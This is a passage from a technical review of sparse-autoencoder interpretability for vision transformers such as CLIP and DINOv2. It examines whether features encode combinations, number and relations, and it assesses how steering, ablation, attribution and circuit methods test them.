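A conjunction feature is therefore weak evidence that the ViT itself has computed the conjunction. A ReLU feature for "exactly three" or "same as" would be better evidence that the ViT has done more than record the parts. This argument is weaker for number in TopK SAEs, because competition between features can create new boundaries between numbers. Suppose features for two, three and four have the scores $4n-4$, $6n-9$ and $8n-16$ for $n$ objects. The "three" feature outscores the other two only at $n=3$,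 where the scores are 8, 9 and 8, even though every score is linear in $n$.

Zhang and colleagues also show that an SAE with 1,000 features can express 500,500 possible descriptions by using them singly or in pairs, without dedicated features for the combinations. But if non-examples lie inside the smallest convex region containing a concept's examples, no number of jointly active ReLU features can separate the two. This can happen when a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of its parent category, such as one breed from all other dogs.

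### Choosing features one at a time

An ordinary SAE computes all its scores at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that this favours nearly perpendicular features, which makes it hard to keep a combination and its parts in one dictionary. For example, the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both $a$ and $b$.

Their alternative, a matching-pursuit SAE, chooses the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. With all three directions in the dictionary, it needs no threshold to activate only the dog feature for a dog alone and only the combined feature for a dog on a leash.

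But the method doesn't remove the tendency to absorb. If the dog has a strength of 1 and the leash 0.8, the combined feature scores highest, with 1.27, and contributes 0.9 to each. The dog feature then gets only the remaining 0.1, although the dog is fully present. This may help explain why Grandien and colleagues found no parent–child links for a matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP. They attribute this to the SAE's training, which makes similar features activate together less.

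Costa and colleagues tested matching-pursuit SAEs mainly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Features chosen early tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. By analogy, a matching-pursuit SAE trained on a ViT might first represent a familiar scene with one feature for the whole, then add features that correct the details. Combination features would then be prominent whether or not the ViT itself represents the scene as a unit.

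### Concepts as mixtures

These SAEs all assume that a concept is a direction along which an activation can extend without limit. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al.) proposes a different geometry for DINOv2, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which describes each token as a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of reference points called archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. One mixture might place a patch among kinds of animal, another among positions in the image, and a third among depths. In geometry, the set of all possible sums is called a Minkowski sum.

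The idea follows from how attention works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues stress that the empirical support is preliminary. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed the image's tokens with less error than their SAE did. However, the comparison favours the archetypes because they are fitted to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

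If the hypothesis is right, the meaning of a combination depends on which mixtures its parts belong to. "Rabbit" and "foreground" could both have a weight of 1 because they belong to different mixtures. If "dog" and "cat" were in the same mixture, they would have to share that weight, so a token that carried information about both might have 0.5 of each. Adding a cat would lower the weight of "dog", and a feature with a fixed threshold could miss the pair.

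The hypothesis also implies that activations alone aren't enough to identify the basic parts. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether it came from two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

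### Useful without being unique

Combination features can still be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. A "dog on a leash" feature can help to find photographs of leashed dogs, or to reveal that a dataset rarely shows dogs without leashes. For these purposes the feature only has to fire on the right images, even if another training run would have learned separate features for the dog and the leash.

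The reply is weaker when someone uses the feature to describe the ViT. New images can test whether the feature finds scenes of predation. The claim that CLIP has a concept of predation is about how CLIP works, and it would be more credible if similar features appeared with other seeds and dictionary sizes but not in a ViT with random weights. Even if the feature passed all these checks, it might play no part in CLIP's output.

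## Changing a feature and observing the result

A feature can respond to exactly the right images and still have no effect on the ViT's output. Researchers test for an effect with an intervention, in which they change the feature's activation inside the network, keep the image the same, and compare the output before and after.

Interventions can also help choose between labels for a feature. Suppose a feature fires on a photograph of three dogs. If the feature encodes number, suppressing it should lower the model's confidence that there are three dogs but not its confidence that there are dogs. If it encodes how much of the image the dogs fill, suppressing it should lower both.

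Combinations are harder to test, because an intervention moves the activation along the feature's decoder direction regardless of what made the feature fire. The merged "dog on a leash" feature from the last section has the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the separate directions for the dog and the leash. Setting it to 1.41 in a picture of an empty room adds $a+b$, so the model responds as if the room contained both. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the ViT represents the combination as a unit. Suppression is more informative, because removing the merged feature removes both objects, whereas removing something specific to the relation should leave the dog and the leash in place.

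### Steering CLIP towards words

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how strongly individual features can move CLIP's output. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and converted the matches into probabilities. They then set one feature to a fixed strength on every patch and calculated the probabilities again. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability afterwards, the feature's steerability, summed over the words, is

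$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

Squaring gives a higher score to features that concentrate the probability on few words. Suppose the probability is spread thinly over many words before steering. The score is then close to 1 if steering moves all of it to one word, and about $1/n$ if steering divides it equally among $n$ words.

Joseph and colleagues sampled 12,000 features from CLIP's last layer and steered each at a strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. Of these, 1,322 (11 per cent) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. The paper gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical of CLIP's deeper layers. That range depends on the threshold of 0.10, which is the score of a feature that divides the probability equally among ten words.

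A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to "dragon". Features for "tree" and "apache" had similar steerability scores, but the "tree" feature promoted words for trees, while the "apache" feature spread its effect over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

The score is a poor guide to abstract themes. A Brazil feature that promoted 20 Brazilian words equally would score 0.05 and count as unsteerable, while a feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would score 0.5. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores whether the promoted words are related. The formula also counts decreases in a word's probability. If CLIP assigned half of its probability to one word and steering spread that half over thousands of others, the score would be 0.25, although the feature promoted no particular word.

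The vocabulary is another limit. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "rings", but no single word consistently, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary lacked the right term. Relations would often have this problem because no single word means "a snake eating a frog". A feature that promoted "snake" and "frog" might represent the relation or only the two animals.

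In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons from the last layer, steering features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and steering neurons reached about 50. But this SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so a neuron was more likely than a feature to provide a new word, and the SAE's advantage comes from the size of its dictionary.

A strength of 150 on every patch may also be unlike anything in a real image. Joseph and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why many features had little effect or promoted hundreds of words at once. Some features might influence the output only together with others, which would be a particular problem for number if several features encode it jointly.

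### Removing misleading features

The same study also removed features to correct CLIP's mistakes. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP can misclassify gender because of hair colour. In Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto landscapes, it can misclassify the type of bird because of the background. Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active when the misleading property was present and set them to zero.

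Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 77.78 to 81.11 per cent for CelebA and from 22.43 to 24.61 per cent for Waterbirds. Removing random features made almost no difference. The gains are small. The CelebA percentages all fit a group of 180 images, so the model probably classified only six more photographs correctly. When the researchers allowed other groups to lose up to four percentage points, accuracy on the worst-affected group reached 86.67 per cent for CelebA and 36.6 per cent for Waterbirds.

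The effect was larger for images with a misleading word written on them. Removing 495 features, about 1 per cent of the dictionary, raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.79 on one of three test sets and by 0.04 and 0.06 on the other two. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that groups of features for hair, scenery and text influence CLIP's decisions. Waterbirds comes closest to testing combinations, because CLIP's mistakes there come from the usual pairing of a bird with its habitat. But the intervention removes features for the habitat, not a feature for the pair.

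### Editing patches

Stevens and colleagues edit patch tokens in a way that keeps the SAE's own errors out of the result. They encode the activation $x$, change the chosen entries of $f(x)$ to get $f'(x)$, decode, and add back whatever the original reconstruction had missed. The result is

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(f'(x)-f(x)\big)$$

If nothing changes in $f(x)$, then $x'$ equals $x$ exactly. Without this correction, a change in the output could come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction rather than the feature.

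In the first task, a linear classifier used CLIP's [CLS] token to classify birds into 200 species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. When the researchers suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing a feature for the black "necklace" on a Canada warbler's chest changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

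These changes are more informative than a drop in accuracy, because each new species lacks the property that the feature supposedly encodes. For a feature that encodes number, the corresponding result would be a change from "three dogs" to "two dogs" or "one dog", not from "dog" to "cat".

In the second task, a linear classifier used DINOv2's activations to label every patch with a category. Suppressing a "sand" feature on all patches changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Suppressing a "bed" feature changed the bedspread's label to table but left the pillows labeled as pillows. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed the label for a van.

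Stevens and colleagues take the limited side effects as evidence that features are functionally independent. But the results are selected examples, without success rates or a comparison with random features, and the researchers found the features by hand. The second task would also be poorly suited to compositional concepts, because its classifier labels one patch at a time and has no output for the number of cars or for one car hitting another.

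### Tracing an activation back to the image

It helps to know what activated a feature before editing the patch where it fires. Attention can bring information about a face to the token for a piece of floor, as with the "Elsewhere" features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* therefore looks for the feature's effective receptive field, the parts of the image that drive its activation at a given token.

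The method, CaFE, starts from the feature's activation and works backwards through the SAE's encoder and the ViT. At each step, it divides the activation among the inputs according to their estimated contributions, until every image patch has a score. The researchers compared several ways of doing this and got the best results with AttnLRP, a technique adapted to attention layers. CaFE doesn't edit features, so it shows what activates a feature but not what the feature does.

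To check the scores, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original, beginning with the highest-scoring ones. If the scores are right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. In CLIP ViT-L/14, it recovered faster than when they began with the patches where the feature had fired most strongly. The method brought a modest improvement even for local features.

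Two of the examples involve combinations and relations. A feature that might be labelled "open mouth" also needs eyes and a nose, so the researchers call it "roaring face". The same analysis could help determine whether Fry's eating feature depends on the prey or just on the predator's mouth. A feature called "Despair" is most active on the floor in the background, but the scores highlight spilled pills. According to the paper, it fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

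If so, the feature depends on two distant things and can be most active at a patch that contains neither. Its activation map would be useless for finding them, and covering the floor in the photograph might hardly affect the feature. Even a map that highlights both the pills and the face wouldn't show that the feature requires both, because a feature that adds its responses to the two would produce the same map.

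The insertion test could distinguish them if researchers looked at the shape of each curve. The table uses the earlier additive and conjunction features, $A+B$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1.5)$, with the pills and the face in place of the dog and the leash:

| Inserted so far | Additive feature | Conjunction feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pills | 1 (half of its final value) | 0 |
| Pills and face | 2 | 0.5 (its final value) |

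The additive feature recovers in two steps, while the conjunction feature stays off until both objects are present. An average over many features would hide this difference. The evidence for "Despair" consists of examples, so it would still be useful to test images with only the pills and images with only the face.

The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer and marked those whose most strongly activated patches didn't match the parts of the image that caused the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14 per cent of the sample. Because the sample was small, the true share in that layer could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. The researchers also describe their judgements as subjective.

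The paper describes these features as encoding highly abstract and often compositional concepts, and gives "knight in armour" and "three" as examples. "Three" may be a rare case of a feature for an exact number in an image encoder. However, the paper reports no test with two or four objects, and the feature might respond to a written "3", since CLIP can read. A simple first step would be to check whether the scores fall on three objects or on a digit.

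### Turning an edited activation into a picture

A changed prediction doesn't always reveal which visual property an edit affected. Gu and colleagues therefore convert the edited activations back into an image. Their method, RecSAEI, scales the activation $z$ of one feature on a patch by a factor $\gamma$ and moves the patch's activation $h$ along the feature's decoder direction $w$:

$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z\,w$$

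A $\gamma$ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 4 makes it four times as strong. If $z$ is 2, a $\gamma$ of 0 subtracts $2w$ and a $\gamma$ of 4 adds $6w$. The edit covers the patches that together hold at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited patches then pass through the ViT's last layer to a separately trained decoder, which produces the picture.

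Scaling can't switch on a feature that is off, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The method could weaken a "three" feature in a picture of three dogs, but it couldn't use that feature to add a third dog to a picture of two. Steering to a fixed strength, as Joseph and colleagues do, doesn't have this limitation.

The decoder accepts only patch tokens, so editing a feature of the [CLS] token takes a detour. Gu and colleagues calculate how the [CLS] feature's activation $y$ would respond to small changes in each patch, which gives a gradient $g_p$ for patch $p$. They then look for patch features that are both present in the image and influential. If patch feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ and decoder direction $w_k$, its score is

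$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big| z_{p,k}\; g_p^\top w_k \big|$$

The edit combines the directions of the highest-scoring patch features, each weighted by its influence $g_p^\top w_k$. These features must be active in the selected patches. When Gu and colleagues dropped this requirement and ranked features by influence alone, 96 per cent of the top 128 were inactive there, and strong edits became less stable.

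The researchers tested this on 128 [CLS] features from DINOv3, with five bird photographs for each. After every edit, they passed the new picture through DINOv3 and measured the [CLS] feature again. Editing the top patch features changed it by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features. The edits to the top features were also larger, but their effect was still almost ten times as great relative to the size of the edit.

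The patch features that supported one [CLS] feature represented different simple properties, including colour, shape and the presence of an object. Editing these features together was more specific to the target than steering directly along the gradient only when the edit combined more than about 32 of them, and the effect levelled off at around 128. A [CLS] feature can therefore depend on many different, simpler features.

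This doesn't make the [CLS] features compositional in the sense of representing number or relations. The examples include a bird's neck changing from brown to grey with black spots, a white stripe on a duck's face, and taller, brighter car headlights. Each of these properties belongs to a single object, however many patch features support it.

An "Elsewhere" feature, which Gu and colleagues interpret as indicating that an object is present, ranked first among patch features in all three published breakdowns. Its very high activation raises its score, but it still ranked third by influence alone in the one case with detailed figures. When an edit used only a few patch features, this one made the effect less specific. Such a general feature could rank first for many unrelated concepts, which could mislead anyone tracing a compositional feature.

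### What the decoder can hide

The intended changes didn't always survive the conversion into a picture. The table shows how often editing a feature changed it in the intended direction once DINOv3 had processed the new image, how often its activation never fell as the edit grew stronger, and the rank correlation between strength and response:

| Edited feature | Intended direction (per cent) | Never fell (per cent) | Rank correlation |
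|---|---|---|---|
| Patch feature | 64.4 | 63.1 | 0.71 |
| [CLS] feature, through patch features | 87.0 | 73.9 | 0.93 |

Random changes would go in the intended direction about half the time, so 64.4 per cent is a modest success rate. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAEs and the decoder.

Much of an edit's effect on the [CLS] feature can disappear in the conversion. With 256 patch features and a moderately strong edit, the target feature rose by 99.8 inside the network but only by 33.9 after the conversion. An edit of the same size directly along the gradient raised it by 342.5 inside the network, but after the conversion it was 18.5 lower than in the unedited reconstruction, and the picture had broken down.

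An unchanged picture is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no visual meaning. This would be a serious problem for features that encode the number of objects, because adding a dog means redrawing patches that now show lawn, and the method edits only selected patches. A "several dogs" feature could have a clear effect inside the network and still leave the picture with one dog. The decoder might also draw a larger dog, which would make the feature wrongly appear to encode area.

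### Circuits built from parts

The methods so far change one concept in one layer. The circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead link features in successive layers. The gradient method behind them, attribution patching, predicts what would happen if a feature $u$ returned to its median activation $u'$. The importance of its link to a feature $d$ in the next layer is

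$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the model's score for a class, measured relative to its average score over all classes. Suppose $u$ is 3 and its median is 1. If each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5 and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2, or 2.

To test the resulting circuits, the researchers set everything outside a circuit to its median and measured how much of the class score remained. This measure, called faithfulness, is

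$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})}$$

Over 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the circuits scored 94.1 per cent for the supervised ViT, 85.1 for DINOv2 and 82.3 for CLIP, while random circuits scored 27 to 30 per cent. Each figure summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so these scores don't mean that a few features account for 94 per cent of a decision. Much of the result depended on a correction for noisy gradients, without which CLIP's circuits scored only 52.2 per cent.

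One circuit shows how the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate the early layers. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Although the network builds this last feature from colour and shape, it represents a single thing rather than a combination, as does a dog feature built from snouts, ears and fur.

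In the circuit, two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and together they reach 0.62. The researchers suggest that the two jointly help to construct the later feature. The increase is weak evidence for this, because any two perpendicular directions with those similarities would reach 0.65 when added. Another single feature in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68, higher than the pair. The similar strength of the two links is better support for joint construction. Removing each feature separately and then both would test it directly.

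Even a correct circuit may not show how the parts combine. When both parts are present and their medians are zero, each part has a gradient of 1 for both the additive feature and the conjunction feature, so attribution patching gives each part an importance of 1 in both cases. It misses the effect of the conjunction feature's bias of −1.5, which switches the feature off when either part is missing. The researchers note that bias terms reflect interactions between features but leave these terms out of their main analysis.

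The circuits also average each feature over the tokens, which discards the number of objects and the information about position needed to identify relations between them. If a "dog" feature fires equally on every dog patch, its average is the same for three dogs that cover ten patches each as for one dog that covers 30. The links between layers include the effects of attention between tokens, but only as a total, so for a snake eating a frog, they can't show whether the snake's tokens influenced the frog's or the reverse.

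ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti on them, and the ViT's freight-car feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers also intervened on seven classes with such misleading associations, removing one feature for each class. The model became better at distinguishing pictures of the true class from pictures with only the associated thing (average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its overall accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). Graffiti without a freight car could mislead the model, which suggests that the model partly added up the evidence instead of requiring all the parts.

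### Editing number or a relation

None of these five studies reports editing an SAE feature for number or a relation in a ViT and measuring the expected change. The closest results come from other kinds of intervention. Lepori and colleagues made a fine-tuned CLIP model treat matching objects as different, but they used a probe direction rather than an SAE feature. In *DifFRACT*, amplifying numeral features changed how many objects appeared, but those features process text in an image generator.

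A direct test could suppress a candidate feature and check several properties of the scene at once:

| Candidate and image | Result if the label is right | Result if a simpler explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly three", three dogs | The estimated number changes, but "dog" is as strong as before | "Dog" becomes weaker because the feature encodes area |
| "Dog on a leash", a leashed dog | Both objects remain, but the link between them weakens | Both objects weaken because the SAE merged them |
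| "Eating", a snake eating a frog | Both animals remain, but eating becomes less likely | Only the evidence for an open mouth weakens |

CLIP's caption scores would measure the last result poorly, because they often don't reflect which object has which property. Probes on the image vector would be better, provided they had passed the tests for area and for swapped roles. Researchers would also need to suppress unrelated active features by the same amount as a control, since any large enough edit might disturb a fragile relation.

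A failed edit would be harder to interpret. If features for "at least two" and "at least three" also encode the number, the model could still recognise three dogs with its "exactly three" feature suppressed. Suppressing all these features together would help to distinguish redundancy from a feature the model doesn't use.
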